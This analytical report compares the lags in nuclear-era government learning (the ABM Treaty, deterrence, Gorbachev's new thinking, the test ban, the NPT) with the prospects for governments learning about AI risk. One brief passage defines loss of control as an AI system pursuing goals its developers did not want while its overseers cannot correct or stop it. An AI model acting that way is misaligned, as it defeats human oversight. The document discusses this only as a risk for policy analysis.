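# How quickly governments learned about nuclear danger, and how quickly they could learn about AI risk

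## What the comparison asks, and the terms it needs

In June 1967 the US secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, tried and failed to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that defending cities against nuclear missiles could make both countries less safe. Kosygin held that offensive weapons were the root problem, as Read records in *Discussion of ABMs and Strategic Arms Limitations at Glassboro*, a State Department summary of the talks. Five years later, on 26 May 1972, the two governments signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, or ABM Treaty. Anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems are designed to shoot down incoming nuclear warheads. The two governments stated in the treaty's preamble that limiting these systems would help curb the race in offensive arms and lower the risk of nuclear war. The State Department listed this among the two sides' "common premises"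 in its analysis of the text.

Nuclear weapons were by then 27 years old. For most of that time, Miller and Arbatov write in *The Rise and Decline of Global Nuclear Order?*, the United States and the Soviet Union had almost no serious dialogue about them. Officials on each side had to work out what the weapons were good for, which of them made war more likely, and how the other would respond. The learning lag is the number of years between the first clear written statement of an idea about such questions and its acceptance by one government, by its rival or in an agreement between them. Governments now have to form a view of artificial intelligence, which many of its developers call dangerous. This report examines how long the nuclear lags were, what shortened them, and whether governments have as much time to learn about AI.

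The five years from 1967 to 1972 are a poor measure of how long it took to change Kosygin's mind. According to a Department of State history, Soviet leaders held up arms talks by tying them to settlements in Vietnam and the Middle East. Then in August 1968, just before formal negotiations were to be announced, Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia. Signing an agreement also doesn't prove that a government has changed its mind. It may sign because the arms race costs too much, and even if its beliefs have changed, it may have reconsidered only its methods and not its goals.

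### Deterrence and the second strike

The strategist Bernard Brodie set out the basic logic of nuclear deterrence in an essay he first drafted late in 1945. He argued that no gain would be worth suffering a devastating nuclear attack, so an aggressor who expects retaliation in kind will hold back. He concluded that the first task of American security was to guarantee that the country could retaliate.

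That guarantee is hard to give, because bombers parked on an airfield within the enemy's reach may be destroyed before they can take off. McNamara explained the problem in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), delivered in San Francisco three months after he met Kosygin. He said strategists normally use "first-strike capability" to mean the ability to destroy the other side's means of retaliating, although the term could simply mean the ability to attack first. The weapons that would survive such an attack and retaliate are a second-strike force. This force had to be able to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after a surprise attack, which McNamara called "assured destruction".

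His figures show roughly how large the margin was. The United States had 1,000 underground Minuteman missile launchers, 656 launchers on 41 Polaris submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. The part on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons. Four hundred of them, delivered on the Soviet Union, would destroy over a third of its population and half of its industry. An attacker could therefore eliminate four out of every five alert weapons and still face ruin, if the rest reached their targets.

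Mutual deterrence exists when each side could absorb a first strike and still destroy the other. Neither side then gains by striking first, so both can wait in a crisis. Each side therefore has an interest in the safety of the other's retaliatory weapons, because a rival who fears losing them has a reason to fire early.

Neither government behaved as though it accepted the corollary. Miller and Arbatov point out that both aimed their missiles at the other's missiles, which increased the number of targets and then the number of weapons needed to cover them. In *Recommended FY68–72 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces*, a draft memorandum to President Johnson, McNamara wrote that each country seemed to see the other's forces as a possible means of striking first. In San Francisco he said that the Soviet Union was probably not seeking a first-strike capability, but that the question was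 in a sense irrelevant because the United States would plan for the worst plausible case whatever Soviet intentions were. American intentions would not have reassured a Soviet planner who reasoned the same way.

### Why a shield can feed an arms race

A small invented example shows why a shield over a country's own cities may be more threatening than it looks.

Suppose Blue and Red each have 100 single-warhead missiles. A missile fired at an enemy silo destroys the missile inside seven times out of ten. Each government would regard 20 warheads on its cities as unbearable. If Blue strikes first and fires all its missiles at Red's silos, 30 Red missiles survive, and 30 warheads land on Blue. So Blue does not strike, and neither does Red, for the same reason.

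Now Blue builds 25 interceptors, each of which stops one warhead. They are nearly useless against an all-out Red attack, since 75 warheads still land. But if Blue strikes first and Red retaliates with its 30 surviving missiles, only five warheads get through. Blue may have wanted only to protect its people, but Red sees a rival that could attack first and withstand the retaliation.

Red can restore its position by building more missiles. To land 20 warheads against 25 interceptors, it needs 45 surviving missiles, which means starting with 115. But missiles take years to build, and Red does not know how many interceptors Blue will have by the time they are ready. Red cautiously plans for 50 and builds up to 140 missiles. Blue stops at 25 interceptors, but it now faces 40 new silos and adds 40 missiles of its own to cover them.

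| Stage | Red missiles | Red missiles left after a Blue first strike | Warheads landing on Blue in retaliation | Warheads landing on Blue if Red attacks its cities first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defenses | 100 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| Blue builds 25 interceptors | 100 | 30 | 5 | 75 |
| Red builds 40 more missiles | 140 | 70 | 45 | 115 |
| Blue builds 40 more missiles | 140 | 42 | 17 | 115 |

By the end, Blue has paid for a shield and 40 missiles, and a Red attack on its cities would be worse than before Blue started building. Red's retaliation has again dropped below the level needed to deter Blue, so Red has reason to build again.

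McNamara called this the "action-reaction phenomenon". In his San Francisco speech, which the U.S. Department of Defense released in full as *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he argued that if the United States deployed a heavy ABM system, the Soviet Union would increase its offensive forces enough to cancel the advantage.

His own department was doing much the same in the other direction. The McNamara memorandum considers a very heavy Soviet ABM system, which did not exist but which the Pentagon could not rule out. It recommends paying for a response anyway, with $3.2 billion over five years for Poseidon submarine missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads and $214 million for decoys and similar aids for the Minuteman force. The hypothetical Soviet system would have cost the equivalent of $25 billion over five years, about seven times as much. These are American estimates,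 and Poseidon had other uses, but they fit the view at the time that offense was cheaper than defense.

US war planners also reacted to Soviet missile defenses. In early 1968 the US Air Force's Strategic Air Command (SAC) had more than 100 Minuteman missiles, over a tenth of the land-based force, assigned to attack them, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017). Moscow had 64 interceptors at the time, by the Federation of American Scientists' count, and it later emerged that the system could have handled only six or seven incoming missiles. An adviser on the National Security Council staff had judged in 1966 that a very small number of missiles with decoys could probably overwhelm it, but SAC's planners evidently did not want to rely on that judgment.

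Kosygin was not necessarily being obtuse. The case against missile defense assumes that the rival will respond, that it can respond more cheaply than the defender can build, and that deterrence will hold. Someone who doubts that deterrence will hold will see interceptors as the only thing that would save lives if it fails. According to the National Security Archive, the Soviet position at the time was that defense was moral and offense immoral. McNamara himself did not reject all missile defense. In the same speech in which he explained the action-reaction problem, he announced a limited American ABM deployment directed at China.

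### Arms control without disarmament

Disarmament means getting rid of weapons. Arms control is cooperation between adversaries to make war less likely, less destructive or cheaper to prepare for. It may leave the number of weapons unchanged or even allow an increase.

The ABM Treaty shows the difference between arms control and disarmament. It allowed each country two defended areas with no more than 100 interceptors apiece, and forbade a defense of the whole national territory. It did not remove any offensive warheads, and its preamble mentions nuclear disarmament only as an intention for later. The treaty assured each government that its retaliation would get through, which meant in practice that each agreed to leave most of its own population undefended. Miller and Arbatov put the peak of the superpowers' combined arsenals in 1986, fourteen years after the signing. Advocates of arms control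 judged it by whether either side had a reason to shoot first, not by the size of the stockpile, which would make it look like a failure.

### What "AI risk" means

In this report, "AI risk" covers misuse, loss of control, and accidents or miscalculation between states. Public debate about AI is broader, ranging from unfair hiring software to human extinction.

Misuse is harm that someone intends. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) gives the example of a system that helps scientists synthesize new drugs but could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm. A system that acts with little supervision pursues something its developers did not want, and the people responsible for it cannot correct or stop it. Accidents and miscalculation between states include a military system failing at a bad moment and a government mistaking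 the other side's malfunction for an attack.

Miscalculation is the AI danger with the closest Cold War precedent, and most of what governments learned about crises applies directly to it. Misuse partly resembles the fear that terrorists might obtain a bomb. Loss of control has almost no nuclear counterpart, because a warhead has no aims of its own and the danger always came from a human decision or a mechanical fault. The uncomfortable corollary of deterrence still applies, since a government could suffer if a rival failed to control its systems. Klyman and Piliero quote Jason Matheny, a former US deputy national security adviser, who wanted an AI equivalent of the permissive action link, the coded lock that prevents unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. He called it a safety technology that you would want your competitors to have too.

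Investment in AI safety may create a paradox similar to that of missile defense. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety can raise the overall risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. This result is theoretical, and no observed case supports it. But it resembles the argument that Kosygin would not accept, that a measure that protects when nobody reacts to it may do the opposite once somebody does.

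### Where the two technologies differ

Private companies build most advanced AI, whereas governments built the bomb. Klyman and Piliero report that in 2023 firms produced 51 notable machine learning models and governments produced two, so officials must learn about the technology largely from businesses with a commercial stake in what they conclude. AI is also a general civilian tool. A country can run nuclear power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade, but no comparable line separates harmless AI systems from harmful ones, so restraint on AI costs an economy far more. Finally, experts disagree about how large the danger from AI is. Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed that one bomb could destroy a city, so the disputes that followed were about what to do next. The disagreement over AI gives officials who would rather wait a respectable reason to do so.

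Klyman and Piliero conclude that these differences outweigh the similarities, though they still recommend talks between Washington and Beijing modeled on the Soviet-American ones. Hatz is more hopeful about the analogy. She argues that a comparison can supply concepts and warnings even if the technologies are not closely alike, and that learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself useful. Her defense is strongest where the comparison concerns institutions, because the physics of a weapon probably has less effect on how a defense ministry absorbs an unwelcome idea from outside experts than on how a system of inspections works.

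A more troublesome objection is that nuclear agreements may have depended more on the superpowers' strategic position than on how well they understood the danger. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarizes, argue that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in keeping other countries from getting the weapons. They expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers share an understanding of what stability would mean there. If vulnerability was the main cause in the nuclear case, better teaching would not have brought the agreements much sooner, and an American or Chinese official could understand AI risk and still see no reason to sign anything. But if ideas were the main cause, the lag depended on how they spread, which governments can influence.

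## Telling learning from tactical adjustment

To measure how long an idea took to reach a government, a historian has to determine when the government accepted it, and a signed treaty is not enough to establish that. A leader who scraps missiles only because he cannot pay for them has made a tactical adaptation, which is a change of policy made under pressure or for advantage without a change of belief.

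### What scholars mean by learning

Nye (1987), in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, applied the concept of learning, which scholars had used mostly in international economics, to five areas of the Soviet-American nuclear relationship. In simple learning, people use new information to change their means but keep the same goals, as when an air force moves its bombers to safer airfields after a report on Soviet missiles. In complex learning, they recognize that their goals conflict or rest on false beliefs, and they change the goals, as when a government gives up seeking superiority after concluding that superiority frightens its rival into arming.

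Complex learning can be hard to tell from tactical adjustment because most goals serve some further goal, so anyone who calls a change complex has to say which goal changed. McNamara wanted Kosygin to stop trying to defend Soviet cities. That required complex learning if defending cities was the goal, but only a change of method if the goal was to keep Soviet citizens alive and interceptors were one way of doing it.

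Levy's *Learning and foreign policy* (1994) defines learning more broadly, as a change in someone's beliefs or in his confidence in them, or the development of new beliefs, skills or procedures, as a result of observing and interpreting experience. By this definition, a president can learn something and not change policy, and what he learns can be false. Bar-Siman-Tov's *Adaptation and Learning in Conflict Management, Reduction, and Resolution* adopts this definition and Levy's distinction between causal learning, about what leads to what, and diagnostic learning, about the situation and the other side's intentions or strength. McNamara's San Francisco speech contained a belief of each kind, and an official could accept either without the other. The causal belief was that a heavy shield would lead Moscow to build more missiles, and the diagnostic belief was that Moscow was probably not seeking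 a first-strike capability.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock distinguished five ways scholars use the word "learning". In the neorealist usage, states learn when they adjust to shifts in power, whatever anyone in them believes. In the belief-system usage, the content of policymakers' beliefs has to change, and in the cognitive-structural usage, their thinking has to become more complex, better integrated or more self-critical. A fourth usage places learning in the routines and culture of organizations. In the efficiency usage, people have learned only if they match means to ends better than before. The choice of definition matters a good deal, because a bankrupt government that disarms has learned in the neorealist sense even if every official in it still wants the weapons back.

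Levy rejected the efficiency sense. An observer would need well-confirmed laws of social behavior to know that a new belief matches means to ends better, and no such laws are available. Mistaken lessons also change policy, so a definition that excludes them leaves out much of what scholars want to explain. The neutral sense is also the practical one for dating ideas, because a historian can say when a government accepted mutual deterrence without first settling whether it was wise. Beliefs about AI should be dated the same way, since experts still disagree about which of them are right.

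### Whose learning, and about what

Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, separates factual learning, about what nuclear weapons physically do, from inferential learning, about what follows for policy. People who agree on the facts can draw different inferences. Some conclude that governments must abolish the weapons, some that nuclear forces should give nobody a reason to fire first, and some that superiority is worth having. Knopf uses the distinction to argue against the optimistic view that nuclear weapons automatically make leaders cautious. Leaders have to learn how destructive the weapons are and which actions are too risky, and they may draw other lessons instead.

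He has also listed the disputes over the word "learning", starting with whether to use it neutrally or as praise. Khan and Jacobs (2014), in *The Challenges of Nuclear Learning in South Asia*, give an example that is hard to simply praise. Pakistan's development of battlefield nuclear weapons might be correct simple learning, because it addressed Pakistan's tactical problem, and incorrect complex learning, because such weapons can prolong and intensify insecurity on both sides. Khan and Jacobs also report that some South Asian scholars say "adaptation" where others say "simple learning". This blurs a useful difference, because an official who switches weapons after finding out that the old ones don't work has learned something, if only about means, while one who switches because parliament cut his budget may have learned nothing.

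Scholars also disagree about whether institutions can learn or only the people in them. What an officer learns can outlast his posting if his colleagues write it into their standard procedures, but often they don't. Levy cites Lloyd Etheredge's argument that the US government failed to learn from the Bay of Pigs, the botched invasion of Cuba in 1961, partly because telling the truth was personally risky for subordinates.

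Knopf argues that cooperation becomes more likely when leading officials in different countries share certain lessons. India and Pakistan drew different lessons from their military standoff of 2001–2002. According to Khan and Jacobs, India concluded that a long mobilization could force welcome changes in Pakistani policy, while Pakistan concluded that its counter-mobilization and nuclear weapons had deterred India. Each government probably came away more confident about standing firm in the next crisis.

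### From a changed mind to a changed policy

Levy described three stages from experience to policy, which Bar-Siman-Tov extends to four. First, leaders interpret an experience and change their beliefs. Second, they consider a new policy if they think they need one to reach their objectives. Third, they have to overcome obstacles to the change and build agreement around it. Fourth, political institutions have to provide the support needed to carry it out.

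The sequence can break down even at the top. Yuri Andropov led the Soviet Union for fifteen months in the early 1980s, during its war in Afghanistan. Levy cites Sarah Mendelson's argument that Andropov had concluded that withdrawal was necessary but politically infeasible. If the country's leader could not act on that belief, an analyst in a Moscow institute had little hope of doing so. Agencies can also disregard a new judgment, as the Strategic Air Command evidently did with the view that a few missiles could overwhelm Moscow's defenses.

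Policy can also change when nobody has learned anything, as when a new leader brings views he has held for decades. Levy illustrates the difference with Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which programs played a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal. Some players learned from the results of the first round and wrote new strategies for the second. But a strategy can also spread by crowding out its competitors, which doesn't require any player to change his mind. A change of leader often works the same way, although the people who picked the new leader may have done so because they had learned something.

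Levy also notes that if leaders revise their beliefs exactly as the evidence warrants, by the rules of probability, any competent leader would reach the same belief from the same evidence. The leader has still learned, but his learning adds nothing to an explanation based on the events alone. A leader's beliefs affect history only where another leader would have interpreted the same events differently.

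### Five tests

A leader who has learned and one who has merely adapted may behave identically while the pressure lasts. We can tell them apart by looking at how they act in situations where their behavior should differ.

| Test | If the leader learned | If the leader only adapted | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the change continue when pressure eases? | The policy stays when money returns or the rival relents | The old policy comes back | A treaty can hold an unconvinced government in place |
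| Do private records show the new belief? | Minutes, letters and diaries give the same reasons as the speeches | Officials write privately of buying time or of impressing the rival | People write memoirs and give interviews after they know how things turned out |
| Did the change cost the leader something? | He gives up weapons, allies or political support that he valued | His concessions are cheap or easy to reverse | A desperate leader will pay a high price too |
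| Did budgets and forces change? | Spending, deployments and war plans follow the new doctrine | Only the speeches change | Forces take years to alter, and agencies can obstruct |
| Did the change outlast the leader? | Successors and officials keep to it | It ends when he goes | The leader may have learned without convincing anyone else |

The last two tests are more informative about institutions than about individuals. McNamara would have failed the fourth because he announced an ABM deployment in the same speech in which he explained the action-reaction problem. He does better on the second because he expressed much the same worry about how each side interpreted the other's forces in his draft memorandum to President Johnson.

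Private records matter so much because politicians use historical lessons to argue for their policies. These lessons help determine what counts as a threat (Lebow and Zhang 2024, *History, Learning, and International Relations*), so a politician has reason to cite them whether or not he believes them. Harry Truman justified American intervention in Korea partly by the failure to stand up to Hitler at Munich. Jack Snyder, a political scientist, thought Truman used Munich as a means of persuasion, while Levy thinks Truman believed the comparison. Truman's public speeches can't settle the disagreement.

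The first test is the best guard against mistaking a response to pressure for a change of belief, but it is hard to apply because the pressure rarely lifts while everything else stays the same. A partial substitute, in line with a suggestion of Levy's, is to compare people in power with people out of it, or officials in ministries with different interests. If people who are under none of the pressure come to hold the new belief, pressure can't be the whole explanation. A public statement passes none of the five tests on its own, and that includes anything the US and Chinese governments said about AI risk in 2026.

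### Gorbachev's new thinking

Mikhail Gorbachev became general secretary in March 1985. Over the next few years he began to argue that the Soviet Union could not make itself secure by military means alone or at other countries' expense. Soviet specialists had named this outlook "new thinking". If Gorbachev meant it, this was complex learning, because he had replaced the goal of outmatching the West with one of security that both sides could share.

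The obvious rival explanation is that the Soviet Union was falling behind the United States and its allies economically, could no longer afford the arms race, and retreated as declining powers do. Wohlforth's *Cold War Endgame* presents both sides of the disagreement in neighboring chapters, one by Robert English on the contingency of the outcome and one by Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks on economic constraints. English had already written a book arguing that new thinking had intellectual origins. A 2001 review of that book in *America* magazine, "Russia and the Idea of the West," noted that much of the earlier literature had concentrated on institutions and power, and had stressed economic decline and the burden of the arms race.

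Stein (1994), in *Political learning by doing*, replied that decline does not determine how a leader will respond to it. A weakening power can retreat, but it can also leave its consumers with less and continue as before. In a 1983 estimate that Stein cites, the US Central Intelligence Agency evidently expected something like the second course. It saw significant potential for Soviet strategic forces to grow and thought that political and economic factors would do little to restrain them. Andropov, with much the same economy, pulled out of talks on intermediate-range missiles after NATO began deploying its own.

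Stein attributes the difference partly to Gorbachev himself. She calls him an "uncommitted thinker" on security, meaning he started with few fixed views and was open to what experts told him. He was also highly motivated to learn, because he wanted domestic reform and needed a calmer world to carry it out. He learned by trying a policy, getting quick feedback and revising his view of the problem. Once in office, he created groups of experts from the institutes, the press and the ministries. His interpreter, Pavel Palazchenko, told Stein that Gorbachev made almost no major decision without expert advice.

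An uncommitted thinker is an odd model of complex learning. If Gorbachev had no firm goals in security policy, he had none to give up. He still learned by Levy's definition, which counts the development of new beliefs, but the old goals belonged to his predecessors and the Soviet military. Part of the apparent change in Soviet thinking may therefore have come from the change of leader. Stein reports that Tetlock and Richard Boettger analyzed Gorbachev's speeches and classed him as a traditionalist until March 1985, when he became leader, and an ardent reformer afterward. That would be remarkably fast learning. Stein rejects the earlier speeches as evidence because rising Soviet politicians could not say what they thought, and she is surely right. But if he was hiding reformist views before 1985, he had already done some of his learning, and his promotion explains more of the change than his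 later learning does.

The experts had begun earlier. The political scientist Jeffrey Checkel traced new thinking to IMEMO, a Moscow research institute with links to two of Gorbachev's key advisers, Aleksandr Yakovlev and Yevgeny Primakov. He found early versions of the ideas there in the 1960s, when Soviet institutions kept them from reaching the leadership. By the 1980s the foreign-policy crisis was deeper and the specialists had a better chance of being heard, though their influence on policy still depended on politics. Levy cautions that when epistemic communities, the networks of experts whose knowledge governments recognize, are divided, a leader can choose the experts who already agree with him and then cite their expertise. It is therefore unclear whether Gorbachev took his ideas from the institutes or went to them for ideas that suited him.

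His record on the five tests is mixed. The first test can't be applied because the economic pressure never eased. The comparison with Andropov helps a little, but Andropov had only fifteen months, and he may have wanted more change than he could get. Georgi Arbatov, who directed the Soviet institute that studied the United States, told Stein that the review of the Afghan war under Andropov did not address the more fundamental questions of Soviet security, so the review looks like simple learning at most.

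The private evidence favors learning, with a large reservation. Gorbachev recalled that before he took office, he and Nikolai Ryzhkov, then head of the Central Committee's economic department, had collected reports from a wide range of specialists on what the country needed to change, which suggests he wasn't inventing reasons afterward. But that recollection dates from 1989, and Stein interviewed him and his advisers between 1989 and 1993, when they had reputations to protect. His foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, wrote that the main purpose of foreign policy was to create favorable conditions for reform at home, which a skeptic could quote as a plain description of tactical adaptation.

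The evidence that Gorbachev learned is stronger in the concessions he made and in his plans for military forces. In December 1987 he signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles that was based on the Reagan administration's own "zero option", and he withdrew Soviet troops from Afghanistan. He also proposed that both alliances reorganize their conventional forces for defense only. Conservatives in his inner circle increasingly resisted him. Financial trouble might explain some of this, but destroying missiles that already existed probably saved little money, and it is hard to see why a ruler who wanted only breathing space would offer to rebuild his army around a doctrine he did not believe.

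The fifth test is the least reassuring. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, so no Soviet successor could keep or drop the policy. *Institutional Dynamics in Collapsing Empires* (Checkel 1999) stressed the role of individuals in changing post-Soviet policy, given the region's authoritarian legacy, and changes that depend on individuals can end when those individuals leave. By 2018 Knopf was naming Vladimir Putin among the leaders whose rhetoric and actions were eroding the arrangements that had kept nuclear weapons from going off.

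Holloway, in a commentary on an essay by Gorbachev's adviser Anatoli Cherniaev, described the Western debate as being about how much credit Gorbachev deserves and how far outside pressure forced his actions. The two explanations are compatible. Economic trouble explains why he looked for a different policy, and perhaps why his opponents could not stop him for some years, but not why he chose shared security when Andropov had not. So Gorbachev probably learned, changing some of his goals as well as his methods. The case that the Soviet state learned is much weaker.

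Stein's "learning by doing" also implies that policy can change before belief does. She cites psychological research in which people infer their convictions from their own behavior, so a leader who makes a concession for tactical reasons may later come to believe in it. A historian who finds cynical motives in the minutes of the first meeting should therefore check later records for a change in belief.

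The idea took about two decades to get from IMEMO in the 1960s to the Kremlin in the later 1980s. For much of that time, the Soviet Union employed people who had the idea but kept them away from the leaders who could have used it.

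## How many years each nuclear idea took

The figure of two decades for new thinking depends on the start and end dates chosen, and a learning lag is hard to interpret without them.

The time an idea took can be measured from its first clear statement to one government's adoption of it, its rival's acceptance, or an agreement between them. The choice makes a large difference for the proposal to stop nuclear tests. Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, called for a halt in April 1954. The Soviet Union offered in March 1958 to stop if the United States and Britain did too, and President Eisenhower agreed that August to suspend American tests. A treaty followed in 1963 but left underground testing legal. The lag was therefore four years to the 1958 decisions and nine to the treaty, and the Cold War ended without a ban on all tests.

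### Nye's five areas

Nye divided the Soviet-American nuclear relationship into five areas: the weapons' destructive power, the problem of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race, and the structure of deterrent forces. He found more learning in some areas than in others.

Officials learned the basic facts about destructive power first. American surveyors went to Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 to "put calipers on the problem", as Paul Nitze later wrote in a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Nuclear Learning*. But the facts kept changing. The designers of the Castle Bravo test of March 1954 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, according to *Nuclear Deterrence*.

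Governments took longer to conclude that nuclear weapons were unusable. Eisenhower at first spoke casually of using them. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*, during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958 he told his commanders to begin with conventional weapons only, and he told the British foreign secretary that using nuclear ones would "cross a completely different line". Soviet officers were still debating the question in 1965. Nye quotes a General Talenskii, who called it a dangerous illusion that thermonuclear war could serve politics, and a Lieutenant Colonel Rybkin, who replied that ruling out victory in advance would sap morale. The leaders of both countries were probably more cautious than their military writers, though fear of retaliation may not fully explain their caution. The historian John Lewis Gaddis, whom Nye also quotes, thought American restraint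 might owe more to moral scruple and concern for public relations.

The American and Soviet governments shared the fewest ideas about what forces to build. From the 1960s to the 1980s American presidents kept asking for more choices in nuclear targeting, and a 1974 directive required commanders to prepare options ranging from limited to major strikes, according to the National Security Archive's *US Nuclear Weapons Posture During Cold War* (2020). The US-Korea Institute's *Evolution of US Nuclear Strategy* (2011) notes that 35 years after Brodie wrote that the bomb had ended strategy, Robert Jervis was making the same objection to another American plan for fighting a nuclear war. Soviet leaders were determined after the Cuban missile crisis never again to face the Americans from a position of weakness, according to *Preponderance Lost*, a chapter of *America's Cold Warrior*.

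Each side did learn engineering from the other. A Pentagon official told Nye in 1987 that the US Air Force, after watching the Soviets keep their rail-mobile SS-24 missiles in garrison, had decided it might be safe enough to do the same. This was simple learning. It taught Washington how to keep a missile safe, but it didn't bring the two governments any closer to agreeing on how many missiles they needed.

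The United States and the Soviet Union eventually reached partial agreement on arms race stability. Miller recalls in *Nuclear Weapons in a Changing Global Order* that in 1969 McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, was still urging both countries "to limit their extravagant contest in strategic weapons". The test ban belongs here because its advocates hoped that without tests neither side could improve its weapons and the competition would level off.

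### Locks on weapons

The two governments came closest to each other on control of the weapons, and with the least discussion. From the mid-1950s the United States kept nuclear weapons on the territory of its NATO allies. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell 2023) describes them as nominally under American control but in practice available to the allies in wartime. A permissive action link addresses that problem by requiring a code that the people who guard or carry the weapon do not have, so a soldier who steals it or a pilot who decides to start a war on his own cannot detonate it.

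In 1958, Fred Iklé and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, analyzed the danger of an unauthorized detonation. Only four years later, in June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in NATO. The obvious objection, from commanders, was that a code that arrived late would leave them with useless weapons. But the locks removed no weapons from the arsenal, and they strengthened the president's own authority, which presidents usually favor.

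The Soviet leadership pursued the same aim by other means. In Cuba in 1962, its forces stored nuclear warheads apart from the missiles. The defense minister declined to sign an order that would have let the local commander use nuclear weapons on his own authority. During the crisis, the minister cabled twice that nobody was to use them without explicit permission from Moscow.

The four dates are hard to apply to this case. No one can say when Moscow accepted the American idea, because it may never have needed convincing that only the top leadership should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. No treaty followed, and none was needed, because a lock works whether or not the rival has one. The hotline did need an agreement, since both governments had to connect to it. They signed one in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban crisis.

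### The test ban

Eisenhower was not naturally drawn to a test ban and preferred his own proposals. Knopf found that protests in the United States and abroad against nuclear testing and fallout persuaded the Eisenhower administration that arms talks would have to give priority to a test ban.

Inside the government, the idea suffered because its sponsor was unpopular. In January 1958 Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, proposed a network of "control posts" with seismic and other sensors that could detect explosions. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, Lewis Strauss, dismissed the plan, and Stassen resigned the next month. McDonnell thinks Stassen's departure probably helped, because officials such as Dulles could then consider a ban without associating themselves with him.

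Moscow offered to halt nuclear testing on 31 March 1958, just after it finished its own test series and shortly before a long-announced American series was due to begin. Eisenhower complained about the timing. He also told the Atomic Energy Commission to add more tests to the series, in case he decided to stop afterward. In August his advisers were still arguing about which side a halt would favor. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, thought it would hurt the United States militarily, while James Killian, the president's science adviser, thought it would help because the Americans were ahead. Eisenhower adopted a version of the proposal from the State Department, whose secretary, John Foster Dulles, had argued that the country needed to correct its image abroad as militaristic.

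McDonnell believes that Eisenhower, and later Kennedy, saw the moratorium as a step toward curbing the arms race. He may be right, but the 1958 discussions he cites are mostly about relative advantage and world opinion, as one would expect from tactical adaptation. Both governments also tested as fast as they could that autumn before the pause, which fits the same explanation. The Soviet Union carried out 17 tests in September and October and two more in the first three days of November. Eisenhower, who remarked that there had been "more testing than thinking", let the November tests pass.

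Better knowledge then made an agreement harder to reach. By January 1959, data from American underground tests indicated that monitors could reliably detect only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, not 5. The United States now wanted far more detection stations and inspections than Moscow would accept. In February, Douglas Dillon of the State Department told a White House meeting that officials might not have started negotiating a treaty if they had known this the previous summer. He said the aim now was to avoid the blame for failure.

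Banning only atmospheric tests would have avoided the problem, because they are much easier to detect. The United States offered such a ban on 13 April 1959, but Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev rejected it as "deceptive to the world". In 1963 he accepted a similar treaty that also banned tests under water and in space. Ignorance of the idea explains almost none of that four-year delay.

The two sides also came fairly close to agreeing on a broader ban. In February 1960 Eisenhower proposed banning underground tests above a seismic magnitude of 4.75, along with tests in the atmosphere and in space. Khrushchev accepted the outline and suggested that both sides also stop smaller tests, without verification, for four to five years. Eisenhower would agree to only two years, and he left the matter to his successor.

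The Berlin crisis then disrupted the test-ban talks. At Vienna in June 1961 Khrushchev threatened to cut off Western access to the city and insisted on no more than three inspections a year. Kennedy afterward told congressional leaders that the main question was how to break off the talks "so that the Soviets would seem to be responsible". American intelligence had judged in April that Moscow probably hadn't tested in secret. Robert Komer of the National Security Council staff admitted in May that the military case for resuming tests rested less on what the United States would gain than on the growing risk that the Soviets would cheat if it held back. The Soviet Union announced on 30 August that it would test again and did so two days later. The United States followed on 15 September.

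In *Back from the Brink*, an undergraduate thesis, Weil (2011) asks whether Khrushchev had changed his beliefs by 1963 or only his tactics. Weil weighs explanations based on the balance of nuclear forces, the Soviet quarrel with China and Kremlin politics, and concludes that the Cuban missile crisis led Khrushchev to reconsider his beliefs. But Weil also cites George Bunn's recollection that the Soviets had been quite accommodating in the test ban talks throughout the Berlin crisis, which doesn't suggest a sudden change of belief. The missile crisis may well have taught Khrushchev something about brinkmanship, but it is harder to see what it could have taught him about an atmospheric test ban that he didn't already know when he turned one down in 1959.

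### Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons

In 1953 Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace, under which the United States exported civilian nuclear technology in the hope that recipients would use it only for peaceful purposes. Joseph Nye, who helped design President Carter's non-proliferation policy, described the program this way in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Joseph Nye, 1987* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting).

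The United States wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, but it also wanted a nuclear-armed NATO force that included West Germany. Soviet leaders feared anything that brought West Germany nearer to a bomb. According to Scheinman (2021), the Johnson administration was so alarmed when China became a nuclear power in 1964 that it turned from negotiating weapons transfers to Europe to negotiating a worldwide treaty, but McDonnell dates the wish for a treaty to the start of Johnson's presidency in November 1963. By late 1966 the American and Soviet governments had agreed that existing arrangements for sharing weapons within NATO could continue and that West Germany would have no independent nuclear capability. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons followed in 1968.

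Giving up the NATO force looks like complex learning, since the administration dropped one goal after finding that it stood in the way of another. The Soviets had less to learn. Scheinman observes that their leaders readily saw the benefits of keeping nuclear arms from Germany and Japan. Governments absorb an idea quickly when it helps them stay stronger than everyone else. McDonnell calls the treaty "a conspiracy of sorts" by which the superpowers legitimized their own arsenals and denied the bomb to others, especially their own allies.

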